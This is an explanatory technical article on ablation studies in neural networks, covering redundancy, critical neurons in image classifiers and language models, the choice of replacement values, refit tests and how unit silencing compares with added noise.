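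The same would apply to a classifier. Suppose one unit detects stripes, another detects the outline of a horse, and either is enough to label a photograph as a zebra. Silencing them on clear photographs would give the same result as silencing two copies of the same detector. In deep shadow the stripes might disappear, and the label would then depend on the outline unit alone, whereas two stripe detectors would both fail. Repeating the joint test on several kinds of images can therefore show where one unit can substitute for the other.

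Whether two units do the same job also depends on which output is used. Both may keep "zebra" in first place but affect the scores for "horse" and "tiger" differently. They are then interchangeable for a system that uses only the top label, but not for one that uses all the scores.

Substitution can also be partial. Mahdavi and colleagues measured the loss in walking performance in a simulated walking circuit. The loss was 0.017 for the full circuit, 0.912 without one neuron, and 0.078 with a different neuron in its place. Whether the replacement neuron counts as a backup depends on how much loss is acceptable. The loss with the replacement is within their limit of 0.10 but exceeds their stricter limit of 0.05.

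### The order in which units fall silent

When more than two units are silenced, the damage curve depends on which ones are silenced first. A random order mixes important and unimportant units. Ranking the units and silencing them from one end of the list can produce a very different curve for the same network.

Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity*, studied VGG16, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They ranked the feature maps in a deep layer by how strongly each responded to one class of images. When they silenced the most active maps first, accuracy on that class fell steadily to chance. When they silenced the least active maps first, accuracy typically rose slightly until most of the maps were silenced, then dropped abruptly. The same layer might therefore look brittle or highly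 redundant, depending on which maps were silenced first.

The gap between the two curves shows how unevenly the maps contribute. If they all contributed equally, the order in which they were silenced would make no difference. Zhao and Zhang found that the gap narrowed as they shuffled a larger share of the training labels, so networks that had memorized more relied on more maps for each class.

Activity is only a rough guide to importance, since a unit can respond strongly to something irrelevant to the label. Amjad and colleagues therefore also ranked units by mutual information, which measures how much a unit's output reduces uncertainty about the class. They simplified each output to "active" or "inactive". For each setting, they trained 35 or 50 fully connected networks, using MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They silenced units by setting them to zero.

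In one group of MNIST networks with dropout and two hidden layers of 100 units, Amjad and colleagues silenced 80 units of the first layer. Compared with random silencing, accuracy was 21.9 percentage points higher when they silenced the least informative units and 47.4 points lower when they silenced the most informative, a gap of almost 70 points. In the second layer, choosing units by how informative they were made no clear difference. They attribute this to redundancy, since the units there were active and informative but the network could lose many of them.

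Ranking units across the whole network gave a misleading result. In the same kind of network, silencing about half of all hidden units, starting with the supposedly unimportant ones whose on-off state varied least, left accuracy 51.2 points lower than random silencing did. Units in the first layer scored lower than those in the second, so the procedure removed almost the entire first layer and left the second with almost no input. Amjad and colleagues think this explains why Morcos and colleagues found that informative units mattered little. Within a layer, informative units tended to matter more, but the most informative layer was also the most redundant.

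Silencing units from both ends of a ranking can also help distinguish inactive units from spare ones. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, about 70 units were active. Keeping only those 70 preserved accuracy, and silencing only those 70 destroyed it, so the rest of the layer contributed almost nothing. In the fourth layer of one network, 100 of the 500 units were enough for full accuracy, but Amjad and colleagues had to silence about 250 of the top-ranked units to reduce accuracy to chance. Some units outside the top 100 could therefore at least partly compensate when the top 100 were silent. This is much better evidence of redundancy than an unchanged score after silencing the bottom 400, since those units might have been doing nothing.

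No ranking of single units fully captures how they combine or overlap. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two on-off units, where one class occurs exactly when the units differ and the other when they match. Each unit alone carries no information about the class, but together they determine it. Two identical units, by contrast, both rank highly although the network could manage with one. Treating units as simply on or off can also mislead. In another CIFAR-10 network, more than half of the units in one layer were always on, but silencing them lowered accuracy because the strength of their activation carried the information. For networks with sigmoid units, or with both batch normalisation and dropout, the link between a unit's information and its importance was weak or inconsistent.

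### A few critical units can hide from random tests

A network can survive random damage and still depend heavily on a few units. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, showed this in an Inception-v3 network trained on ImageNet, with 17,216 filters before its final layer. Silencing 20 random filters didn't change its accuracy. Silencing the 10 filters they ranked most important lowered it from 74% to 38%. Silencing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, and silencing the top 30 reduced it to chance.

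The random test was unlikely to find these filters, because a random set of 20 has only about a 2.3% chance of including any of the top 20. Almost every such test would show that the network is robust to losing 20 filters, which is true for a typical set of that size.

The ranking uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Applied to a network, it is a unit's average contribution to accuracy across all the combinations of other units that might be working. If the network has n units and V(S) is its accuracy when only the units in the set S work, the value of unit i is

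φᵢ = (1/n) × the sum, over every set S without i, of [V(S with i) − V(S)] / (number of sets of that size without i)

Dividing by the number of sets gives every set size equal weight. A unit that never changes accuracy gets zero, and two units that are interchangeable in every set get the same value.

An equivalent way to compute unit i's Shapley value is to switch the units on one at a time in every possible order and average the rise in accuracy when unit i joins. In the backup pair, a unit adds 39 points if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 20. In the chain, a unit adds nothing if it joins first and 40 points if it joins second, so its value is also 20.

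Silencing one unit at a time would give each backup a score of 1 and each link a score of 40, so a researcher could easily overlook the backups. The Shapley value credits each pair with 40 points, but it gives all four units the same score. Distinguishing a backup from a link in a chain therefore still requires the interaction between the units in each pair.

The number of filter sets in an exact calculation for Inception-v3 would have more than 5,000 digits. Ghorbani and Zou instead sampled random orders, silenced the filters one by one by fixing each filter's output at its average, and recorded the drop in accuracy at each step. They stopped following an order once accuracy had collapsed, and stopped sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100. They kept separate images for the final test so that the ranking didn't just reflect chance features of the test images.

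For four classes, including carousels and zebras, silencing the 40 filters ranked most important to that class sharply reduced the network's ability to recognise it but left overall accuracy intact. Shapley rankings were generally better at finding the filters that do the most damage when silenced together than rankings by the drop in performance from silencing each filter alone. Backups for some of the filters could explain this, but so could other interactions between filters.

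Training can reduce this concentration without removing it. Ghorbani and Zou trained a smaller face classifier with dropout on its filters, and it tolerated the loss of important filters better than a version without dropout. Removing its 30 most important filters still destroyed its performance.

### Controls for targeted damage

More of Inception-v3's top 100 filters were in the early layers than in the later ones. A random set drawn from the whole network will tend to come from the layers with the most filters, so it may differ from the targeted set in depth as well as importance. Drawing as many random filters from each layer as the targeted set has there would separate the effect of importance from that of depth.

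Highly connected units raise a similar problem, because removing one also removes many connections. Jagdev, Bertram and Yu (2026) controlled for this in two ways in *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks*. They simulated 1,000 spiking neurons, including hubs with unusually many connections, and removed the 7.5% of excitatory neurons with the most connections. For comparison, they removed the same number of excitatory neurons at random and, in a separate test, the same number of connections at random.

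| What was removed | Peak response to a stimulus | Peak coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 50 spikes per second | about 20 |
| Random neurons | slightly below the intact peak | about 17 |
| Random connections | about 38 spikes per second | about 13 |
| Hubs | about 10 spikes per second | about 11 |

Coherence here measures how regular the network's rhythm is. It fell by 9 when the hubs were removed, by 3 when random neurons were removed, and by 7 when the same number of connections were removed at random. Most of the damage to the rhythm may therefore have come from losing so many connections. The response to a stimulus fell by 40 spikes per second without the hubs but by only 12 without the random connections, so here it mattered a great deal which connections were lost. Jagdev and colleagues didn't measure classification accuracy, but both controls would work in a classifier.

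### Critical neurons in large language models

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) found even smaller critical sets in much larger networks. They studied 21 language models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They added noise to each model's input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and silenced them from the top of the list until the model's perplexity rose at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

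In Gemma-7B, silencing three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 10 to more than 10²¹. Llama-3.3-70B has about 1.1 billion neurons by one count, and silencing seven of them raised its perplexity from 5.4 to nearly 4 million. A model that spread its guesses evenly over its whole vocabulary would have a perplexity of at most a few hundred thousand, so the damaged models must have given almost no probability to the correct token. The critical neurons were mostly in the outermost layers, in the part of the fully connected layers that writes to the running total.

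The damage often came suddenly. Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France and silenced three neurons one after another. "Paris" was still the model's top answer after the first two, with a probability of 0.74 and then 0.46. After the third, its probability was 0.000005, and more than 30,000 other tokens ranked above it. A test that recorded only the top answer would have shown no loss until the third neuron.

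Qin and colleagues conclude that the collapse depends on losing the neurons together. The Paris sequence alone doesn't establish this, because silencing the third neuron might have caused the same collapse with the other two intact. Silencing the third neuron first would settle this for the Paris question. If accuracy held, the three neurons would show the large positive interaction expected of backups, though a threshold in later layers could also produce it.

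Models that combine images and text show a similar dependence on a few neurons. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports a set of four critical neurons, two near the start of the language model and two near its end, that stayed the same whatever object the images showed. Silencing equal numbers of random neurons had a negligible effect in both models tested. The random neurons came from those already classed as non-critical, so this control shows that the critical set is unusual but doesn't test whether other critical sets exist.

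### What random sampling can establish

Random silencing gives a good estimate of the average loss, which may be what matters to an engineer whose chips fail at random. It can also estimate each unit's average importance, because every random order includes every unit. Ghorbani and Zou found their critical filters this way. But random silencing can't show that no small set of units is critical.

Testing random sets of units can show that fatal sets are a small share of all sets, but it can't show that there are few of them. If 10 random sets, matching the number of random orders that Morcos and colleagues used, all turn out to be harmless, up to 26% of all sets of that size could still be fatal, at the usual 95% confidence level. If 1,000 sets are all harmless, the limit falls to about 0.3%. But Inception-v3 has about 2 × 10⁶⁶ possible sets of 20 filters, so about 6 × 10⁶³ of them could still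 be fatal.

Random sampling can also miss strong interactions between neurons. Mahdavi and colleagues tested 24 random pairs in the walking circuit and found an interaction of exactly zero in every pair. But another pair in the circuit had an interaction of −0.89, on a scale where 1 is roughly a complete loss of walking. Someone who had tested only the random pairs would have concluded that the neurons acted independently.

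A directed search is better at finding critical units, but it may also pick up units that aren't critical. Qin and colleagues silenced neurons strictly in the order of their list, so a critical set of 28 may include some that were merely high on the list. Restoring each neuron in turn, with the others still silent, would show which ones the collapse requires. The search also returns only one set, so it doesn't rule out others.

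Mahdavi and colleagues tried a faster method that silences a large group of neurons at once. If performance holds, the whole group is dispensable. If it doesn't, the method splits the group and tests the parts. In five of seven runs, this reduced the walking circuit to its known minimum of 148 neurons in fewer than 100 tests.

Such a search works best if silencing more units never raises accuracy, but in classifiers it sometimes does. Amjad and colleagues found a layer in which accuracy rose again as they silenced the units ranked 500th to 600th, having already silenced the higher-ranked ones. The opposing pair from the first table would also mislead a group search. Silencing both units at once leaves accuracy unchanged, so the search would discard them as dispensable, although silencing either one alone lowers accuracy by 40 points.

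## If accuracy falls, was information lost or was the rest of the network misled?

Accuracy can fall for either reason, and a single silencing run can't distinguish them. A silenced unit still passes a number to the next layer. That number no longer carries information about the image, but later layers process it like any other activation, which can cause errors beyond those due to the lost information.

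*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the two causes deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of whatever the unit's activation conveyed about the particular input. Spoofing is the harm caused by what the replacement value conveys instead. The replacement value can make later layers treat the image as a different one, or it can conflict with the signals from intact units in a way that never occurred in training.

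Suppose a network separates cats from dogs with two hidden units. A snout unit has an activation of 6 for every dog and 4 for every cat. An ear unit has an activation of 1 for a probable dog and 0 for a probable cat, and it is right for 80% of the animals of each kind. The score is the sum of the two activations minus 5.5, and the network answers "dog" when the score is positive. The intact network gets every photograph right. If half the photographs show dogs, silencing the snout unit has these effects:

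| Replacement value | What happens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The score is always negative, so the answer is always "cat" | 50% |
| The snout unit's mean, 5 | The ear unit decides | 80% |
| The snout unit's value on a random photograph, 4 or 6 | That other photograph decides | 50% |
| The best constant, anything between 4.5 and 5.5 | The ear unit decides | 80% |

The snout unit's information is missing in every row. Losing it lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, to the 80% that the ear unit reaches alone. Setting the snout unit to zero lowers accuracy by another 30 points because of spoofing. No photograph gave the unit an activation of zero, and the network responds to that value as it would to overwhelming evidence for a cat.

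The four rows are the standard choices, known as zero, mean, resampled and optimal replacement. The experiments described so far don't all use the same one. Amjad and colleagues used zero, for example, while Ghorbani and Zou used each filter's mean, so the sizes of their accuracy drops aren't directly comparable.

### Why the best constant does the least damage

Li and Janson prove that the optimal constant gives the smallest loss of any replacement that doesn't depend on the input. (Loss is a measure of error that, unlike accuracy, also registers how confident the network is.) Let g(a) be the average loss over all inputs when the unit is fixed at the value a, and let a* be the value for which g is lowest. Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can do better than a*. Resampling draws a new value A for each input, but the draw has nothing to do with that input. Its average loss is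 therefore the average of g over the values drawn, and an average can't be lower than the minimum:

average of g(A) ≥ g(a*)

In the example, resampling picks 4 or 6 with equal probability. Using either value as a constant gives a 50% error rate, so resampling does too, whereas a constant of 5 gives 20%.

The proof fails if the replacement depends on the input. Replacing the snout unit's activation with 4 for cats and 6 for dogs would cause no errors, but only because the replacement values identify the class. The proof also doesn't cover noise injection, because adding noise leaves the original signal in place.

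All constants give later layers equally little information about the input, so any drop in accuracy beyond that of the optimal constant must come from spoofing. The optimal constant's drop can also include some spoofing, because every available constant may mislead the network a little. That drop is therefore best read as an upper limit on the effect of deletion.

Li and Janson couldn't derive the constant from a formula, so they started from the mean and adjusted it step by step to reduce the loss. This finds a good value but not necessarily the best. The guarantee covers only the loss used for the fitting, and the constant with the lowest loss may not give the highest accuracy. In a classifier, the fitting images should include every class. If they showed only dogs, any constant above 5.5 would make the example network classify every image as "dog", and silencing the snout unit would look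 harmless.

### How much of a drop can be spoofing

Li and Janson compared the replacements in GPT-2-small, an early language model, on the task of choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence. They silenced one attention head or one fully connected layer at a time and measured how far the predictions moved from the intact model's.

For the median component, the drop with the optimal constant was 11.1% of the drop with zero, 33.0% of the drop with the mean and 17.7% of the drop with resampling. So for a typical component, the choice of value accounted for about nine tenths of the apparent importance under zero and two thirds under the mean. These percentages show that spoofing can make up most of a measured drop, but they can't be carried over to the accuracy of an image classifier, because the components are much larger than single units and the measure was loss.

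The choice of replacement value also changed which components looked important. For comparison, Li and Janson used a task-specific replacement, the component's activation on the same sentence with different random names, which removes the relevant information but keeps everything else consistent. The ranking of components under this replacement had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking under the optimal constant, 0.828 with resampling, 0.825 with the mean and 0.590 with zero.

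### No ready-made value is always the mildest

Setting the snout unit to its mean did less harm than setting it to zero, but Morcos and colleagues found the opposite in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Zero did significantly less damage than the mean, even though they computed a separate mean for each position in a feature map. They therefore used zero in all their other silencing experiments.

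Replacing a ReLU unit's activation with its mean can mislead later units more often than replacing it with zero, because the unit may be at zero for most images. Suppose a unit is at zero on 90 of 100 photographs and at 10 on the other 10, so its mean is 1, a value it never takes. If a later unit responds to anything above 0.5, replacing the activation with zero stops it from responding on the 10 photographs where it should, while replacing it with the mean makes it respond on the 90 where it shouldn't.

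Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that the harm grows as the replacement moves away from this default. They therefore tested the neuron's most common value alongside the usual replacements. They silenced randomly chosen neurons in the attention layers of four models, one of them a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs. These are the accuracies for three of the models, in per cent, with half of those neurons silenced:

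| Model | Intact | Zero | Mean | Most common value | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 80.3 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 47.7 | 39.3 |
| Mistral 7B (language) | 60.1 | 48.0 | 49.7 | 51.3 | 17.9 to 27.0 |
| RoBERTa (language) | 73.0 | 48.7 | 51.1 | 52.6 | 16.1 to 24.8 |

In the vision transformer, replacing neurons' activations with zero, the mean or the most common value had statistically indistinguishable effects. Which neurons were silenced mattered more than which value was used. This is what you would expect if most of the neurons' activations are spread evenly around zero, because the three values would then be almost the same. Pochinkov and colleagues found this pattern when they plotted activations in RoBERTa.

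Resampling did worse everywhere in the table, but the method differed from Li and Janson's resampling. Pochinkov and colleagues took replacement activations for the vision transformer from images of random pixels, and those for the language models from random characters, random tokens or generated text. Some of the extra harm may therefore come from giving later layers activations that no real photograph produces.

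The ranking of replacement values can also change with the share of neurons silenced. With 90% of RoBERTa's attention neurons silenced, accuracy was 11.2% with zero, 10.5% with the mean and only 6.4% with the most common value, the reverse of the ranking when half were silenced. In the vision transformer, every replacement left accuracy at 0.5% or less, by which point a better replacement could no longer help.

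Some researchers check their conclusions by repeating an experiment with a second replacement value. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) did this with seven language models in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. For each of 67 points of English grammar, they silenced the 1% of units that responded most to it, once with zero and once with the mean. They then tested how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence of a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The drops in accuracy from the two replacements had a correlation of 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL.

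The near-perfect agreement is less reassuring than it seems. In those five models, the mean activation was only about 0.00001 to 0.0001 in magnitude, so replacing activations with the mean was practically the same as replacing them with zero. In GPT-2 XL, the mean often differed significantly from zero, and the two replacements gave quite different results. The check also used a single mean across all units in all layers, which may be no more typical than zero for a unit whose own average is far from it.

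Changing the replacement value from zero to the mean affected the random control more than the selected units. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.61 percentage points on average, and setting random units to zero lowered it by 1.68. With the mean, the drops were 7.88 and 5.82. The gap between the two drops, which is the evidence that the selected units have a special role, therefore shrank from 5.93 points to 2.06. Comparing only the drops from the selected units would not reveal this change.

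Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran a fuller check on five language models and six tasks, including addition and science questions. They identified the components or neurons that mattered most in at least half of a task's examples and replaced their outputs with zero. They then repeated their main experiments using means taken separately for each component and position in the text. The drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for heads and whole layers, and at 0.80 or 0.86 for neurons, depending on how they selected the neurons. Their conclusions held with both zeros and means.

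The sizes of individual drops still changed with the replacement. Li and Subramani measure a set's importance as the extra accuracy lost compared with a matched random set, divided by the intact accuracy. For neurons chosen by one of their two methods, this figure fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in one Llama model and from 0.49 to 0.36 in another. A high correlation shows only that two replacements rank the drops similarly, and both could still produce drops several times larger than the optimal one.

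A small drop in accuracy is therefore more conclusive than a large one. If accuracy holds when the unit's output is replaced with even one substitute that doesn't depend on the input, the network can reach that accuracy on those images without the unit's signal. A large drop when the output is set to zero doesn't show that the network needs the signal, because another value might have done much less harm.

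### The refit test

Even the optimal constant tests only what the network can do with its existing weights. The missing information might still be present in other units that the existing weights ignore. The refit test looks for it by training a new readout, the final step that turns activations into class scores:

1. Freeze the network up to the layer of interest.
2. Remove the chosen units and record the activations of the others on the training images.
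3. Train a new readout on those activations alone.
4. Measure its accuracy on held-back images, and compare it with that of a new readout trained in the same way on the whole layer.

The comparison in the last step matters because a fresh readout may do better or worse than the original even on an undamaged layer.

Suppose the cat-and-dog network also contains an exact copy of the snout unit, with an output weight of zero. Silencing the snout unit still gives 50% accuracy if it is set to zero and 80% if it is set to the best constant. A new readout can give the copy a positive weight and reach 100%, so the layer has lost no information about the class. Of the original 50-point fall, 30 points come from spoofing and 20 from a signal that was available but that the original readout didn't use.

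In the last hidden layer, a silenced unit held at a constant adds the same amount to a class's score for every image, so choosing the constant is equivalent to adjusting the biases. A refit can make the same adjustment and also change all the remaining weights, so if the fitting succeeds, its loss on the training images is no higher than with the best constant.

| Old readout, best constant | New readout | What follows |
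|---|---|---|
| Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds | The network can manage without the units on these images |
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds | The remaining units contain the information, but the old weights don't make full use of it |
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | The information is missing, or is in a form that this readout can't use |
| Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls | The fitting probably went wrong, for example because there were too few images |

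A successful refit doesn't prove that the silenced units were redundant. They may have been inactive, so removing them lost nothing. A second readout, trained only on the silenced units, can distinguish these cases. If it also recognises the classes, both groups of units hold class information. If it does no better than chance, the silenced units probably had no class information for the others to duplicate.

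A failed refit is ambiguous too, because the new readout is usually linear, meaning that it only takes weighted sums, and can miss information that is still there. In the earlier example, the class depends on whether two on-off units match, and all four combinations are equally common. If a researcher silences a third unit that computed the match, the pair still determines the class, but a linear readout can get at most three of the four combinations right, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Retraining several later layers could restore the lost accuracy. But the more layers a researcher retrains, the more likely the network is to have learned the task afresh, so it is useful to compare the result with the same retraining on an untrained network.

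### When a random part of a layer is enough

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of test to the last hidden layer of image classifiers. They took networks trained on ImageNet, kept a random fraction of the layer's neurons, and trained a linear readout on those neurons for a new task. In ResNet50, a readout trained on a random 20% of the layer's 2,048 neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

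Different random picks of the same size gave very similar results, so the information wasn't confined to a particular fifth of the layer. Nanda and colleagues call this pattern diffused redundancy. It is stronger evidence of redundancy than a single successful refit, because almost any sufficiently large group of neurons could stand in for the rest.

How large the group must be depends on the task and the network. Nanda and colleagues measured the share of neurons they could discard and still keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy:

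| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |

The same ResNet50 layer needs about a tenth of its neurons to classify CIFAR-10 images but four fifths to classify flowers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the number of classes may be the reason. Whether a layer is redundant depends on the task and on how much loss of accuracy is tolerated.

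They also looked into why random picks work. A random group of more than about 20% of the layer's neurons did roughly as well as the same number of principal components, so it captures most of the variation that any set of that size could. Reducing the layer to random mixtures of all its neurons worked significantly worse than keeping the same number of actual neurons.

The effect faded when Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 with fewer neurons in the last hidden layer, and a version with only eight needed about 90% of them. Training with dropout, at rates from 0.1 to 0.8, made almost no difference. A wide layer seems to spread information across its neurons without the help of dropout.

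As with silencing, average accuracy can hide an uneven loss. When accuracy fell because too few neurons remained, it fell mostly in a few classes. A 10% loss overall may therefore mean a much larger loss for some kinds of flower.

These results don't show how well the original ResNet50 would perform without 80% of those neurons. The tasks were new, so there was no old readout to compare with, and the researchers trained each readout after removing the neurons. To test the original network, they would have had to silence the neurons, leave the ImageNet readout unchanged and measure accuracy on ImageNet.

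### Recovery by retraining

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, researchers silenced filters in VGG-19, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. The filters were in one of the two layers that mattered most for the network's accuracy. The researchers then froze the layers before the damaged one and retrained the rest.

After 25% of a layer's filters were silenced, one epoch of training (one pass through the training images) brought top-5 accuracy back to within 1 percentage point of the original. The experiment used five damaged copies of the network for each layer. In one layer, accuracy immediately after the damage varied by up to 30 points depending on which filters were lost, yet all the copies recovered. The size of the immediate fall was therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy the network could regain.

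A second experiment alternated damage and retraining until about 80% of the layer's filters were silent. Retraining still brought accuracy back to within 4 points of the original, although the gap grew slightly as damage accumulated.

This is weaker evidence of redundant information than a refitted readout, because only the earlier layers were frozen. The surviving filters in the damaged layer could apparently learn to detect some of what the lost ones had detected, and the later layers could learn new ways to combine their outputs. The result shows that a network with a fifth of the filters in that layer can do nearly the same job, but not how much of the necessary information those filters held before retraining.

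### Why a successful refit doesn't make the network robust

If a chip fault removes some units from a deployed network, the remaining weights don't change, and accuracy stays at the damaged network's level until someone retrains it. For VGG-19, one epoch of retraining meant a pass through about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Any compensation by later layers, by contrast, happens while the network runs and requires no change to the weights.

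Accuracy before and after a refit can differ greatly, as it does for the cancelling pair described earlier, with output weights of 5 and −4. Silencing the first copy leaves only the weight of −4, which reverses every decision. A new readout that gives the surviving copy a weight of 1 restores every answer. The pair is therefore both perfectly redundant, as measured by the refit test, and extremely brittle, as measured by the silencing test.

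A researcher should therefore refit to find out what a layer contains, but not to find out whether a running system will keep working when units are silenced or given noise. The refitted accuracy shouldn't be reported as robustness, because the running network can't refit itself.

### Information lost doesn't depend on the replacement value

Information theory makes the distinction exact. Mutual information with the class, which Amjad and colleagues used to rank single units, can also be calculated for a whole layer. In bits, the loss from silencing one unit is

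information lost = information in all units − information in all units except this one

*Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) builds a measure of vulnerability from this quantity. The formula contains no replacement value because none is needed. A constant is the same for every image, so it adds no information about the class to the remaining activations, and neither does a value drawn at random independently of the image. Replacing a unit's activation with zero, the mean, the optimal constant or a resampled value therefore removes exactly the same amount of information.

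In the original cat-and-dog network, with equal numbers of each animal, the uncertainty about the class is 1 bit. The snout and ear units together remove all of it, and the ear unit alone removes about 0.28 bits. Silencing the snout unit therefore loses about 0.72 bits in every row of the first table, although accuracy is 50% in two rows and 80% in the others. If the layer also contains the unused copy, no information is lost, but the accuracies are still 50% and 80%. The accuracies differ between rows because the later weights are fixed and classify better with some replacement values than with others.

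Gutknecht and colleagues add up the losses from removing each unit in turn and divide by the total information in the layer. They call the result the average degree of vulnerability. It is the number of units on which a typical piece of information critically depends. A companion measure, the average degree of redundancy, adds up what each unit conveys alone and divides by the same total. It gives the number of single units from which a typical piece can be read. For three units, the two measures behave like this:

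| How the units carry the class | Redundancy | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit alone gives the class | 3 | 0 |
| One unit gives the class, and the other two are unrelated to it | 1 | 1 |
| The class depends on whether an odd number of units are on | 0 | 3 |
| Any two units give the class, but one alone says nothing | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that information can survive the loss of any one unit even when no single unit provides it. Looking for units that duplicate each other would miss this kind of protection.

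For both measures, the number of calculations grows only in proportion to the number of units, but each calculation can be hard. Mutual information counts any pattern that distinguishes the classes, including patterns that no later layer could use. If the activations are recorded to many decimal places, a single unit may have a different value for every test image. It would then seem to identify each image and its class, and every other unit would look dispensable. Grouping the activations into coarser levels, such as the "active" and "inactive" used by Amjad and colleagues, avoids this, but how much information is apparently lost then depends on the levels chosen.

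## Why can a network survive silencing and fail under noise, or the reverse?

Silencing a hidden unit removes its contribution to the class scores, which is its activation multiplied by its output weight. Noise leaves that contribution in place and adds a random error, whose size depends on the output weight and the strength of the noise but not on the activation. A network can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

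### What each test does to a score

Suppose that a network chooses between two classes by the sign of a score z. If hᵢ is the activation of unit i and aᵢ is its output weight, then

z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

The margin between two classes has the same form, plus a constant from the biases. Here aᵢ is the unit's weight towards the correct class minus its weight towards the rival. In the first cat photograph, for example, the silenced unit's term was 2 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 1.4.

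Here is what three kinds of damage do to z. The noise on unit i has standard deviation (SD) σᵢ and variance σᵢ².

| Damage | Average score | Variance of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a fixed group of units to zero | z minus the group's terms | 0 |
| Independent noise on every unit | z | sum of aᵢ²σᵢ² |
| Setting each unit to zero with probability p | (1 − p)z | p(1 − p) × sum of aᵢ²hᵢ² |

In the second row, the noise averages zero, so it doesn't change the average score. The score weights each unit's noise by aᵢ, and the variances add because the errors are independent. In the third row, each term aᵢhᵢ stays in the score with probability 1 − p, so its average is (1 − p)aᵢhᵢ and its variance is p(1 − p)aᵢ²hᵢ².

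Positive and negative terms can cancel in z but not in a sum of squares. A network's modest score can therefore be the sum of many large terms that mostly cancel, and noise affects all of them.

### Four networks with identical answers

In each of these four invented networks, every unit has the same activation u, which is either +1 or −1. The correct answer is the sign of u. The output weights add up to 1, so the score is u and the undamaged networks are always right.

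| Network | After silencing | Errors with independent noise, SD 1 | Errors with shared noise, SD 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten units with weight 0.1 | Always right without any nine units | 0.08% | 15.9% |
| 505 units with weight 0.1 and 495 with −0.1 | Always right without any nine units | 37.6% | 15.9% |
| One unit with weight 1 | Chance without its unit | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Two units with weights 5 and −4 | Always wrong without the first, always right without the second | 43.8% | 15.9% |

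When nine units are silenced, the ten-unit network still has a score of 0.1u, which has the correct sign. Independent noise of SD 1 on all ten units adds a variance of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 to the score, an SD of 0.316. The answer is wrong only if the noise in the score exceeds 1, or 3.16 SDs, in the wrong direction. With normally distributed noise, this happens 0.08% of the time.

The second network also tolerates the loss of any nine units. Even if all nine have positive weights, 496 positive units remain against 495 negative ones, and the score is 0.1u. But the negative weights cancel almost all of the signal from the positive ones and none of the noise, which now enters through a thousand units and adds a variance of 1,000 × 0.1² = 10, an SD of 3.16. This is more than three times the signal, so the network is wrong 37.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

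The one-unit network tolerates noise but fails when its unit is silenced. Noise with an SD of 0.3 causes errors only 0.04% of the time, but silencing the unit makes the score zero for every input, so the score no longer distinguishes the classes.

The last network is the cancelling pair that Casper and colleagues used to show that a perfectly redundant unit can still be necessary. Independent noise in the two units gives the network's score a variance of 5² + 4² = 41, or an SD of 6.4, so the pair is wrong 43.8% of the time even though both units encode the right answer.

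### When the two tests agree

Silencing nine units removes 90% of the ten-unit network but less than 1% of the thousand-unit network, so the silencing tests in the table apply very different amounts of damage. If each unit is silenced with a probability of one half, the thousand-unit network has an average score of 0.5u and an SD of 1.58. It is wrong about 37.6% of the time, the same as with noise of SD 1. The ten-unit network fails only if all ten units are off, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. It then has to guess and is right half the time, so its error rate is about 0.05%, compared with 0.08% with noise.

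This agreement isn't a coincidence. The answer depends only on the sign of the score, so what matters is how large the SD is relative to the average. Suppose that the noise on each unit has an SD of s times the size of that unit's activation on the image. The ratio of SD to average is then the same for noise and random silencing if

s² = p / (1 − p)

Noise with an SD half the size of each activation matches a silencing probability of 20%, and noise with an SD equal to the size of each activation matches 50%.

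The match requires three conditions. The noise must be proportional to each unit's activation on the given image. Many units must contribute, with none dominating, so that the total error is roughly normal in both tests. The score must also have no large bias, because silencing shrinks the units' contributions but not the bias.

The one-unit network violates the second condition. For noise of SD 0.3, the matching silencing probability is about 8%. Silencing the unit with that probability gives an error rate of about 4%, a hundred times the rate under noise, because silencing removes the signal completely and noise this weak almost never reverses a signal of size 1.

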